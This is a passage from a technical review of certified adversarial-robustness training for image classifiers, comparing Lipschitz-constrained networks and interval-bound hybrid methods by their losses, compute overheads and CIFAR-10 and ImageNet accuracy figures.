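The simplest suitable loss is a hinge, max(0, √2Lε − M), where M is now the correct class's lead and is negative if the network is wrong. The loss is zero when the image is correctly classified and certified at radius ε. It covers every perturbation within that radius, so training doesn't need to search for adversarial examples.

GloRo uses a smoother loss with an extra class that means "not certified". In the notation of Brau and colleagues, it works like this:

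1. Run the clean images forward to get the class scores.
2. Multiply the layer norms to get L.
3. Add √2Lε to the runner-up's score, and use the result as the score of the extra class.
4. Compute cross-entropy over all the classes, with the extra class never the right answer.
5. Run one backward pass and update the weights.

Suppose L = 1, ε = 36/255 and the scores are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4, with the right class first. The extra class scores 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which is less than 1.5, so the image is certified. The loss is 1.09. If L were 3, the extra class would score 1.8, the image would not be certified, and the loss would be 1.23. Training can therefore lower the loss by widening the margin or by reducing L.

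If an image is misclassified or uncertified, some other class scores at least as high as the right one. The right class then has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing the average loss by 0.69 gives an upper limit on the share of training images that are misclassified or uncertified, provided L is a true upper bound.

Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant that combines the ordinary classification loss with a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the extra class. They adapted it from TRADES, a form of adversarial training, by replacing the attack with the Lipschitz bound.

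### Estimating the norm of each layer

GloRo estimates each layer's norm by power iteration. It multiplies a vector by the layer's weight matrix W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that W stretches most. For a matrix that triples the first value and leaves the second unchanged, starting halfway between the two directions gives an estimate of 2.24, then 2.98 after one round and 3.00 after two.

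The weights change little between updates, so GloRo reuses the vectors and needs only a few rounds each time. Each round uses one vector per layer instead of a whole batch, and takes about as much memory as running the network on a single image.

Power iteration approaches the norm from below. An underestimate does little harm during training, but certification requires the converged value, because underestimating L makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples than that figure allows. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the norm from above and so avoids underestimates.

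LiResNet, a later residual network, also controls its layers by estimating their norms. Its loss, EMMA, sets the required margin based on the current closest competing class, instead of using the same margin for every class.

### Layers that are orthogonal by construction

Other networks compute their weights from free parameters in a way that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) takes a free matrix θ, forms A = θ − θᵀ, and computes the matrix exponential

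$$\exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac12A^2 + \tfrac16A^3 + \dots$$

The transpose of A is −A, so the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also the inverse of exp(A). That makes exp(A) orthogonal. In two dimensions, it is a rotation by an angle t.

SOC has to cut the series short, so the layer is only approximately orthogonal. For a rotation of t = 0.5, stopping after the A² term gives a norm of 1.008, and twenty such layers could stretch a vector by 17%. More terms reduce the error, but each takes another convolution. SOC applies the series to the features of every image, so the computation grows with the batch size. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) reports cutting SOC's time per epoch by more than 30% in networks with many of these layers.

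The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, is exactly orthogonal without a series, but it requires a matrix inversion (*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, 2023). Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid both the series and the inversion by rescaling the columns of the weight matrix just enough to keep its norm at or below 1. This rescaling can shrink the signal. In *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025) show that the outputs of deep AOL networks decay towards zero at initialisation.

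With any of these constructions, every backward pass must also differentiate through the construction. The billion-parameter LipNeXt instead has the optimiser keep the weights orthogonal.

### Convolutions in the frequency domain

A Fourier transform makes it possible to build an orthogonal convolution, because it turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. If every one of those matrices is orthogonal, so is the convolution. Making each slice of the convolution kernel orthogonal doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal.

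This approach takes a lot of memory. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a network called BRONet. For a 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 feature map, BRONet's layer pads the map to 34 × 34 and works with 1,156 complex matrices, while an ordinary convolution uses nine real ones.

BRONet limits the work at each frequency with the formula

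$$W = I - 2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top},$$

where V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. If V has n columns, W reverses n directions and leaves the others alone. With a single column, it is the Householder reflection. The only inverse is of an n × n matrix, and nothing has to converge. One layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, since W is always symmetric and most rotations aren't, but several layers can combine reflections into rotations.

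An older method, LOT, approximates a matrix square root with Newton's method at each frequency. Its developers recommend 64-bit arithmetic. Lai and colleagues found that the result could still fail to be orthogonal when the weights were badly conditioned, for example after a common random initialisation. The certificate is then invalid.

When different layers were swapped into the LiResNet design, its depth had to be reduced if memory ran out. The design had room for twelve BRONet layers, six Cayley layers or two LOT layers.

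### Measured overheads

The table compares constrained networks with unconstrained ones of the same architecture. The GloRo figures are times per epoch. The segmentation figures are times per update for a network that labels every pixel of a photograph and uses orthogonal convolutions. They come from *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025).

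| Method and task | Unconstrained | Constrained | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, MNIST, smaller network | 0.3 s | 0.9 s | 3.0 |
| GloRo, MNIST, larger network | 0.9 s | 3.7 s | 4.1 |
| GloRo, CIFAR-10 | 1.8 s | 6.9 s | 3.8 |
| GloRo, Tiny-ImageNet | 10.7 s | 40.3 s | 3.8 |
| Segmentation, batches of 30 | 79 ms | 188 ms | 2.36 |
| Segmentation, batches of 100 | 254 ms | 276 ms | 1.09 |

Massena and colleagues say the slowdown drops from 2.36 to 1.09 because the network computes its orthogonal weights once per update, whatever the batch size. But a fixed amount of work should add the same time to both batch sizes, and their timings show 108 extra milliseconds for 30 images and 22 for 100. If the larger batch also took 108 extra milliseconds, the slowdown would be 1.43. It is plausible that larger batches reduce the slowdown, but 1.09 may be too low. They trained their main networks with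 batches of only eight images, for which the slowdown was probably above 2.36.

Larger batches do little to reduce the computation an attack loop needs per image, because every image needs its own perturbation. Training with bounded sensitivity should therefore compare best with adversarial training when batches are large.

No published work seems to time one of these networks and PGD training on the same machine. Judging by the pass counts, GloRo's 3.8-fold slowdown on CIFAR-10 corresponds to PGD with three or four attack steps. Ten-step PGD, at 7.7T to 11T, would take two to three times as long per epoch as GloRo, while one-step attacks and free training would be faster than GloRo. These are rough estimates, since GloRo's networks were small and the work per update may have slowed them more than it would a large network. GloRo also trained for 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 115 for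 the standard network.

The comparison with other certified training is clearer. Wong and colleagues' convex relaxation took 517 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, 75 times as long as GloRo, though on a different graphics card. Lai and colleagues report that BRONet takes less training time and memory than LOT, but this comparison doesn't show how much slower BRONet is than an unconstrained network.

### Lost accuracy and the replies

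The main objection to these networks is that they misclassify too many clean images. On CIFAR-10, GloRo reached 77.0% clean accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the standard network. Massena and colleagues' segmentation network, trained for accuracy alone, labelled 92.07% of pixels correctly, compared with 94.41% without the constraint. The mean overlap between predicted and true regions, which gives rare classes equal weight, fell much further, from 64.55 to 51.80. Despite the constraint, this network's decisions were too fragile to certify at useful radii, so the robust versions had to give up more accuracy.

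A network with a bounded slope can't give two images of different classes large margins if the images are close together. If L is 1 and both images need a margin of 0.20, they must be at least 0.28 apart, which is twice the radius of 36/255. Leino and colleagues cite earlier work showing that common datasets are separated well enough for a network to be both robust and accurate in principle.

According to Brau and colleagues, 1-Lipschitz networks with sorting activations such as MaxMin can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, and so can residual networks with ReLUs. But the proofs cover only functions with a single output, while a classifier has one output per class.

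Actual networks still struggle to fit their data. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that fitting the training images generally seems harder for them than generalising to new ones. Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant has too little capacity to give every image a wide margin. Their logit annealing loss therefore stops rewarding images that already have one:

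$$L_{\text{LA}} = -T(1-p)^{\beta}\log p.$$

Here p is the probability of the right class after the loss subtracts a fixed offset from that class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature T (not the time for a training step). With β = 2, the factor (1 − p)² is 0.25 for an image at p = 0.5 and 0.01 for one at p = 0.9, so training concentrates on the first image.

Better layers, losses and data have raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, as the next table shows. The GloRo row comes from Leino and colleagues, and the other rows come from Lai and colleagues.

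| Network | Generated training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | none | 77.0 | 58.4 | – |
| LOT | none | 77.1 | 64.3 | 36.3 |
| AOL | none | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | none | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet with logit annealing | none | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LiResNet | 4 million | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.1 |
| BRONet with logit annealing | 4 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |

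The largest recent gain came from adding four million images generated by a diffusion model to the training data, which raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by 8.3 points. Switching to BRONet and its loss added 0.8 points without the generated images and 0.2 with them. The new layers and loss mattered more on ImageNet. Together with a change to the downsampling, they raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 37.6% and clean accuracy from 47.3% to 49.3% without generated images.

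The gain from four million generated images suggests that the newer networks generalise poorly from the 50,000 original images, in addition to lacking capacity. If they only lacked capacity, having more images to fit should not have helped this much. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. The generated images doubled the set more than six times but added 8.3 points, much less than that rate implies. Adversarial training also benefits from generated images, so more data doesn't by itself close the gap between the two approaches.

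AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table but certifies more images at a radius of 108/255 than any other network trained without generated images. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) attributes this to training that aimed mainly at high robustness, so some of the lost accuracy comes from the choice of training goal. LiResNet or BRONet would be better for anyone who needs only the smaller radius.

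The constraint also restricts the architecture. A standard attention layer computes its weights from its input, so there is no limit on how fast its output can change. Researchers have built attention layers with bounded sensitivity, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The method also works best in ℓ2. Leino and colleagues found that the product of layer norms gives a loose bound in ℓ∞.

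## Methods that combine an attack with a bound

The most accurate IBP-based methods today run an attack during training. The attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and IBP gives an upper bound, and these methods train on a value between the two, set by a hyperparameter. The attack adds an inner loop, but one step is often enough, and an update then takes far less compute than in ten-step PGD training.

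### Why the attack came back

Pure IBP training shrinks some of the weights that help a network classify clean images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, a seven-layer network has 67.49% clean accuracy after IBP training, compared with 91.27% after standard training.

Melis and colleagues report that training on tighter bounds consistently works less well than training on IBP bounds. They cite research that attributes this to the loss, which becomes discontinuous and harder to minimise when the bounds are tighter.

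In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured how strongly different training methods constrain a network. They estimated the width of the tightest possible box around the network's outputs and divided it by the width of IBP's box. A ratio near 1 means IBP is almost exact, which requires strong constraints on the weights. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose steadily as the ratio fell, and the best networks had ratios close to 0. At the larger radii, certified accuracy had no clear relationship with the ratio.

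At small radii, pure IBP constrains the network more than a certificate requires. A slower verifier can use more precise bounds after training, so the network doesn't have to be provably robust under interval bounds alone. Adding an attack to the loss can relax the constraint.

### Mixing the two losses

MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss at the attacked image, L_adv, and the interval-bound loss, L_IBP. Exp-IBP multiplies them instead:

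$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad L_{\text{Exp}} = L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

Both are adversarial training when α = 0 and pure IBP when α = 1. A third mixture, CC-IBP, averages the margins and then computes the loss.

In the earlier two-class example comparing the bounds, the attack found a loss of 0.47, the true worst-case loss was 0.80 and the certified bound was 1.70. With α = ½, MTL-IBP gives 1.09, CC-IBP 0.97 and Exp-IBP 0.90. To match the true worst-case loss, α would have to be about a quarter for MTL-IBP and 0.4 for Exp-IBP. Nobody knows that loss during training, so researchers choose α by trial and error. If α is too small, the mixed loss can fall below the true worst case, so it isn't a certified bound.

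The choice of mixture matters most in deep networks, where the interval-bound loss can be enormous. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) measured this loss before training at radius 24/255 and found about 900,000 for a seven-layer network and 2 × 10¹⁶ for the 18-layer PreActResNet18. With an attack loss of 2.3 and α = 0.01, MTL-IBP would give the deeper network a loss of about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the attack would have almost no influence. Exp-IBP would give 3.3, because 2 × 10¹⁶ raised to the power 0.01 is only about 1.5.

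### Smaller boxes and split networks

SABR computes interval bounds on only a small part of the permitted region. It runs an attack, then centres a box of radius λε on the attacked image, where λ is between 0 and 1. If the box would extend outside the permitted region, SABR moves its centre inwards.

In the small network from the IBP example, with inputs 0.6 and 0.2 and a radius of 0.1, the true minimum margin is 0.8, but IBP guarantees only 0.6. The attack finds the worst input, (0.5, 0.1). With λ = 0.4, SABR's box has a radius of 0.04 and is centred at (0.54, 0.14). Interval bounds on this box give a margin of at least 0.72, so the gap from the true minimum shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08, in proportion to λ. This bound holds for the whole region only because the small box contains the worst input. If the attack misses that input, SABR's loss may be too low.

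TAPS splits the network into two parts. It uses interval bounds to propagate the box of allowed inputs through the first part, then uses PGD to search the resulting box of hidden values for those that do the most damage in the second part. The error of interval bounds grows exponentially with depth, so using them only in the first part avoids much of it. The box of hidden values is too large, which overestimates the worst-case loss, but the search may miss the worst point in the box, which underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each class, which multiplies the compute for the second part. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box.

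### Learning from a robust teacher

CC-DIST and AD-CERT train a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. CC-DIST, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduced, compares the values that the two networks compute just before their final classification layers. It mixes the student's values on the attacked image with interval bounds on those values, which gives a range for each one. It then adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss, equal to the squared distance from the teacher's value on the clean image to the farther end of that range.

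AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, compares the networks' final probabilities and leaves the interval bounds out of the comparison:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. Melis and colleagues prove that, for a given perturbation, this term has the same effect on the student as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. If the teacher gives the right class 90% and the only other class 10%, the term is smallest when the student's margin on the attacked image is log 9, or about 2.2. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

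The teacher's robustness seems to account for only some of the benefit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 35.85% with an adversarially trained teacher and 35.37% with one trained on clean images. MTL-IBP, which has no teacher, averaged 35.05% over three runs, though those runs varied by more than the differences between these results.

### Compute per update

Melis and colleagues list the compute each method needs per batch, extending a table by Mao and colleagues. In the version below, K is the total number of attack steps over all restarts, C is the number of classes, F is the compute for one forward pass through the teacher, and t is the portion of T spent on the first part of a TAPS network. The last two columns assume F = T/3, C = 10 and t = 0.9T.

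| Method | Compute per update | K = 1 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | T | T | T |
| IBP | 2T | 2T | 2T |
| PGD | (K + 1)T | 2T | 9T |
| SABR | (K + 2)T | 3T | 10T |
| MTL-IBP | (K + 2)T | 3T | 10T |
| AD-CERT | (K + 2)T + F | 3.3T | 10.3T |
| CC-DIST | (K + 2)T + at most F | up to 3.3T | up to 10.3T |
| TAPS | 2t + C(K + 1)(T − t) | 3.8T | 10.8T |
| STAPS | TAPS + (K + 1)T | 5.8T | 19.8T |

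The TAPS figures depend heavily on where the network is split. If the second part took half the compute instead of a tenth, TAPS would need 11T with one attack step and 46T with eight.

The entries for MTL-IBP and AD-CERT look one T too low. SABR needs K attack steps and then interval bounds on one box, which comes to (K + 2)T. MTL-IBP also needs the loss at the attacked image, which takes another forward and backward pass and brings the total to (K + 3)T. The table's entries for PGD and IBP add up to the same total.

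Training times for AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 fit the higher count better. At radius 2/255, AD-CERT used eight attack steps and took 26,600 seconds for 160 epochs, or 166 seconds per epoch. At 8/255, it used one step and took 15,900 seconds for 240 epochs, or 66 seconds per epoch. The first run took 2.5 times as long per epoch as the second. The printed formula predicts a ratio of 3.1, and the corrected one predicts 2.6. The closer match isn't conclusive, since fixed work per batch would also reduce the ratio.

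AD-CERT's best settings used a single attack step in three of the five benchmark tasks, even though training with one-step attacks risks catastrophic overfitting. De Palma and colleagues tested a one-step attack that earlier hybrids had used in most of their experiments. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks trained on this attack alone had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best published hybrid network had 36.50%, so adding the interval-bound loss prevented the collapse.

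Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with certified methods have fewer ReLUs that switch on or off within the perturbation radius. They suggest that this makes the loss closer to linear, which suits a one-step attack.

With one attack step, MTL-IBP takes 4T and AD-CERT takes 4.3T even by the corrected count, compared with 11T for ten-step PGD. AD-CERT and CC-DIST also need a trained teacher, and the table doesn't include the teacher's training. That training can be short, since on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, teachers trained for 30 epochs produced students with slightly higher certified accuracy than those trained for 240.

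### What the attack adds to accuracy

The hybrids' accuracies used to be hard to compare because papers used different training schedules, verifiers and tuning. Mao and colleagues built CTBench to train the main methods under the same conditions. They used one seven-layer convolutional network with over ten million weights, trained every certified method on the same schedule for a given task, and tuned each method's settings. They also corrected mistakes in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using averages over the batch.

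In the next table, the AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues, who built their method on CTBench. The CC-DIST figures come from the CC-DIST paper. All the others come from Mao and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean (%) | 2/255: certified (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean (%) | 8/255: certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | ≈0 | 78.71 | ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
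| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |

At 2/255, adding an attack to IBP raises clean accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points and certified accuracy by 5 to 9, which is worth the extra compute for anyone who needs a certificate at this radius. The same is true on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, where IBP has 26.77% clean and 19.82% certified accuracy and AD-CERT has 40.06% and 28.19%.

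At 8/255, adding the attack improves clean accuracy by 1 to 7 points but hardly changes certified accuracy. The best hybrid, AD-CERT, has a certified accuracy only 0.56 points above pure IBP's, and two of the hybrids fall slightly below IBP. AD-CERT's lead may be real, since it averaged 35.78% over three runs with little variation, but Melis and colleagues used a different verifier from Mao and colleagues, which could account for part of it. AD-CERT's weight on the interval-bound loss, α, is 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so training at the larger radius still needs much of IBP's constraint.

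SortNet, which is trained without an attack, does better than all of these at 8/255. Its units are based on ℓ∞ distances, which give it a Lipschitz constant of 1 in that norm. According to Melis and colleagues, it reaches 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy at 8/255, but only 56.94% and 67.72% at 2/255, about the same as pure IBP. So the attack isn't essential for high certified accuracy at the larger radius, although replacing it this way requires a specialised architecture.

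Some of the hybrids' earlier advantage came from poorly tuned baselines. In the original papers, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 10.4 points higher than IBP's at 2/255 and 0.47 points higher at 8/255. After Mao and colleagues retuned both methods, the gaps were 8.4 and 0.13 points. The gap at 2/255 narrowed mainly because IBP's certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 55.99%.

The comparison between the two distillation methods, AD-CERT and CC-DIST, has a similar problem. Melis and colleagues claim an advantage of up to 5.40 points for AD-CERT in a common set-up, with 65.20% certified accuracy at 2/255 against 59.80% for CC-DIST. But CC-DIST reached 64.60% in its own paper. Melis and colleagues ran it with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they concede that more tuning and a different teacher might narrow the gap. CC-DIST had the higher clean accuracy in both comparisons, so it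 may be the better choice for someone who can accept slightly lower certified accuracy.

Mao and colleagues also report that certified training can beat PGD training under attack. At 8/255, SABR kept 36.11% accuracy and PGD kept 35.93%. This is probably due more to a weak PGD baseline than to SABR. EDAC, another adversarial training method in the same benchmark, kept 42.48%, and Melis and colleagues got 42.55% from PGD itself with a shorter schedule.

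### Using the bound to protect a cheap attack

De Palma and colleagues asked whether the hybrid methods could be useful when certificates aren't needed. They tuned these methods for accuracy under AutoAttack, hoping that the bound would let a one-step attack replace a multi-step one.

The first test used plain FGSM, the one-step attack most prone to catastrophic overfitting, to train PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Robustness collapsed about halfway through training at radius 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or a simpler penalty called ForwAbs prevented the collapse at both radii. The settings were chosen on the test images, so the results show that these methods can prevent the collapse but not how reliably they do so.

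The main experiments used N-FGSM, the variant with stronger noise. At 24/255 on the same network, Exp-IBP kept 13.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 12.39% for five-step PGD and 15.83% for ten-step PGD. Exp-IBP's lead over five-step PGD is about the size of the variation between runs. On a five-layer network, Exp-IBP reached 15.26%, about the same as ten-step PGD at 15.28%.

The next table gives results for the seven-layer network trained on a longer schedule of 160 epochs. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs.

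| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 16/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 24/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, 24/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 77.28 / 37.76 | 62.38 / 7.13 | 57.46 / 0.23 | 29.07 / 0.02 |
| PGD, five steps | 79.81 / 37.32 | 64.07 / 18.19 | 49.31 / 11.47 | 28.53 / 5.52 |
| PGD, ten steps | 77.07 / 40.14 | 58.44 / 21.13 | 39.99 / 15.14 | 23.56 / 6.15 |
| Exp-IBP | 76.30 / 38.44 | 31.30 / 20.72 | 23.03 / 14.79 | 6.85 / 3.25 |
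| ForwAbs | 74.26 / 37.92 | 46.54 / 17.61 | 30.15 / 14.39 | 16.85 / 4.31 |
| IBP | 39.37 / 29.43 | 31.65 / 21.72 | 23.51 / 16.73 | 7.29 / 3.78 |

Exp-IBP has higher accuracy under attack than five-step PGD at all three CIFAR-10 radii. At 8/255, where N-FGSM doesn't collapse, Exp-IBP leads PGD by only about a percentage point, and N-FGSM alone is nearly as good. At the larger radii, Exp-IBP prevents this collapse, but its clean accuracy is less than half that of five-step PGD.

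Pure IBP, which uses no attack, has the highest accuracy under attack at 16/255 and 24/255. Its lead over ten-step PGD is within the margin of error at 16/255 but clear at 24/255. However, the IBP network misclassifies three-quarters of clean images at 24/255, so it has little practical use, and ten-step PGD's clean accuracy is 16 points higher. De Palma and colleagues tuned only for accuracy under attack and note that other tuning goals could give a better balance.

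On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs also prevented the collapse, but both did worse than five-step PGD on clean and attacked images. With PreActResNet18, ELLE, the penalty that discourages bends in the loss, was clearly better than the certified methods at every CIFAR-100 radius. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, N-FGSM never collapsed on its own, but adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255. When De Palma and colleagues reused settings tuned for 24/255 at smaller radii, the methods lost a lot of robustness.

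Exp-IBP took slightly less time per epoch than five-step PGD on PreActResNet18. This is expected from the count without weight gradients, which is 3.7T for Exp-IBP and 4.3T for five-step PGD. Much of Exp-IBP's compute goes into the interval bounds.

ForwAbs replaces them with one extra forward pass, plus the backward pass needed to train on the result. It ignores the ReLUs and the centre of the box, and carries only the width through the layers:

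$$\bar\delta^{1} = 2\varepsilon\,|W^{1}|\,\mathbf 1, \qquad \bar\delta^{k} = |W^{k}|\,\bar\delta^{k-1}.$$

Here **1** is a vector of ones. The method adds the widths of the final outputs, multiplied by a weight λ, to the loss on the attacked image. In the small IBP example, each input has a width of 0.2, each hidden unit 0.4 and the margin 1.2. IBP gives the same margin width because every ReLU stays active. When some ReLUs are off or undecided, ForwAbs gives a larger width than IBP.

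The formula contains the weights and ε but not the image, so in principle a single vector could be used for the whole batch, as in power iteration for Lipschitz networks. De Palma and colleagues measured a minimal increase in training time over N-FGSM.

λ is hard to choose in ForwAbs because the widths grow so quickly with depth. The tuned values were around 10⁻²⁴ for PreActResNet18 and 10⁻⁸ for the five-layer network on CIFAR-10. For the five-layer network, De Palma and colleagues first chose a value of about 10, which gave low robustness at every radius. They found the better value only after extending the search to much smaller ones.

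## How speed and accuracy change with model size

Most published timings of certified training come from networks with fewer than 100 million weights. A larger network makes every pass slower. If training time is estimated from the number of passes, the larger network slows standard, adversarial and certified training by the same factor, so the ratios between their training times should stay the same. Whether accuracy keeps rising with size depends heavily on the amount of training data.

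### What changes the cost ratio

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets, a common type of image network, with 6 to 316 million weights on artificial CIFAR-10 images from generative models. Their ten-step attack makes each update take nine times as much compute as a standard one. A whole run took about 7,822 operations per weight per training image at every model size, and this estimate was accurate to within 1% across 233 combinations of network and dataset.

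The number 7,822 is much larger than the 6 in 6ND, the compute for standard training of a language model, because a convolution uses each weight at many positions in the image and the attack multiplies the compute by nine. In a WideResNet, roughly 1/21 of the weights are applied on a 32 × 32 grid, 4/21 on a 16 × 16 grid and 16/21 on an 8 × 8 grid, so the average weight is used at about 146 positions. Multiplying 6 by 146 and by nine gives about 7,900, close to the 7,822 above.

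Running time can still differ from what the pass count predicts, partly because loading and augmenting images takes the same time for a small network as for a large one. On a small network, this fixed time is a larger share of the total, so PGD slows training by a smaller factor. On a large network, the slowdown should be closer to the pass count, which slightly favours methods without an attack.

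Memory matters more as networks grow. An attack loop needs little extra memory, because the software can discard the intermediate values of one attack step before starting the next. Methods that use 16 noisy copies need 16 times the space for those values unless they process the copies one at a time. Interval bounds need at least twice the space.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, measured the memory and time needed to adversarially train ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10 with one RTX 4090 graphics card. LoRA trains only small adapters, while their own method, SAFT, updates only the 3.6% of weights with the largest gradients under attack.

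| Method | Peak memory (GiB) | Seconds per update | Hours for 40 epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 6.55 | 1.118 | 4.86 | 85.04 | 41.16 |
| LoRA | 6.13 | 1.629 | 7.08 | 79.51 | 38.63 |
| SAFT | 5.58 | 1.114 | 4.84 | 82.55 | 41.61 |

The hours are extrapolated from the time per update. SAFT saves no time because it still computes every gradient before discarding most of them. LoRA is 46% slower than training all the weights, probably because its adapters add small matrix products to every pass, including the attack's. Training fewer weights doesn't make adversarial training faster here. Wang and colleagues give no time for standard training, so their figures don't show how much of the 1.118 seconds goes into the attack.

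Intermediate values took up most of the memory in this test. In a larger network, the weights and the values stored with them take up most of the memory. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, each weight needs 16 bytes for its value, its gradient and two running averages. Wang and colleagues calculate that this comes to 1.3 GiB for ViT-B, 16.4 GiB for a network with 1.1 billion weights and 87.9 GiB for one with 5.9 billion, which is too much for an 80-gigabyte processor. These amounts are the same with and without an attack.

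### Keeping a billion weights orthogonal

Keeping layers orthogonal adds further overhead to networks with bounded sensitivity. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue that this is a major reason such networks have stayed small. Their own network, LipNeXt, has up to two billion weights.

An ordinary update adds a small matrix to the weights, and the sum is almost never orthogonal. LipNeXt multiplies instead:

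$$X_{\text{new}} = X\exp(\Delta).$$

Here X is an orthogonal weight matrix and the transpose of Δ is −Δ. This makes exp(Δ) orthogonal, as in skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), so the product of X and exp(Δ) is orthogonal too. The optimiser computes Δ by removing the part of the gradient that would move X off the set of orthogonal matrices (the "orthogonal manifold") and scaling the rest by the learning rate.

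SOC applies the exponential to the layer's full parameter matrix, which can be large, so it needs many terms of the series. LipNeXt applies it only to Δ, the change made by one update. Large networks train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so Δ is tiny and the series can stop early. LipNeXt stops after the squared term if the norm of Δ (the root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, after the cubed term if it is below 0.25, and after the fourth-power term if it is below 1. It uses the full exponential for larger changes.

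For example, a rotation by 0.03 radians has a norm of 0.042. For a rotation of this size, cutting off the matrix exponential's series after the squared term stretches vectors by one part in ten million, so 100,000 such updates in the same plane would stretch them by only 1%. To keep these errors from building up, LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. This takes a singular value decomposition, which would be too slow to run at every update.

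LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a technique that steadies training by moving the weights halfway back to their earlier values every few updates. The average of two orthogonal matrices usually isn't orthogonal. For example, averaging a quarter turn to the left with a quarter turn to the right gives the zero matrix. LipNeXt therefore adds up the recent changes Δ, halves the total and applies it to the earlier weights. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 73.2% with both Lookahead and the correction at the end of each epoch, 72.3% without the correction and 72.4% without Lookahead.

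Hu and colleagues put the extra work of keeping a layer orthogonal at no more than five matrix multiplications per update. For a layer of width d, each takes d³ multiplications. A training pass over n image positions takes about 3nd², so the overhead is at most about 5d/(3n) of the layer's ordinary work. With a width of 4,096 and a batch of 1,000 images of 256 positions each, that would be only 2.7%. The share doubles if the width doubles and halves if the batch doubles.

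### Shifts in place of convolutions

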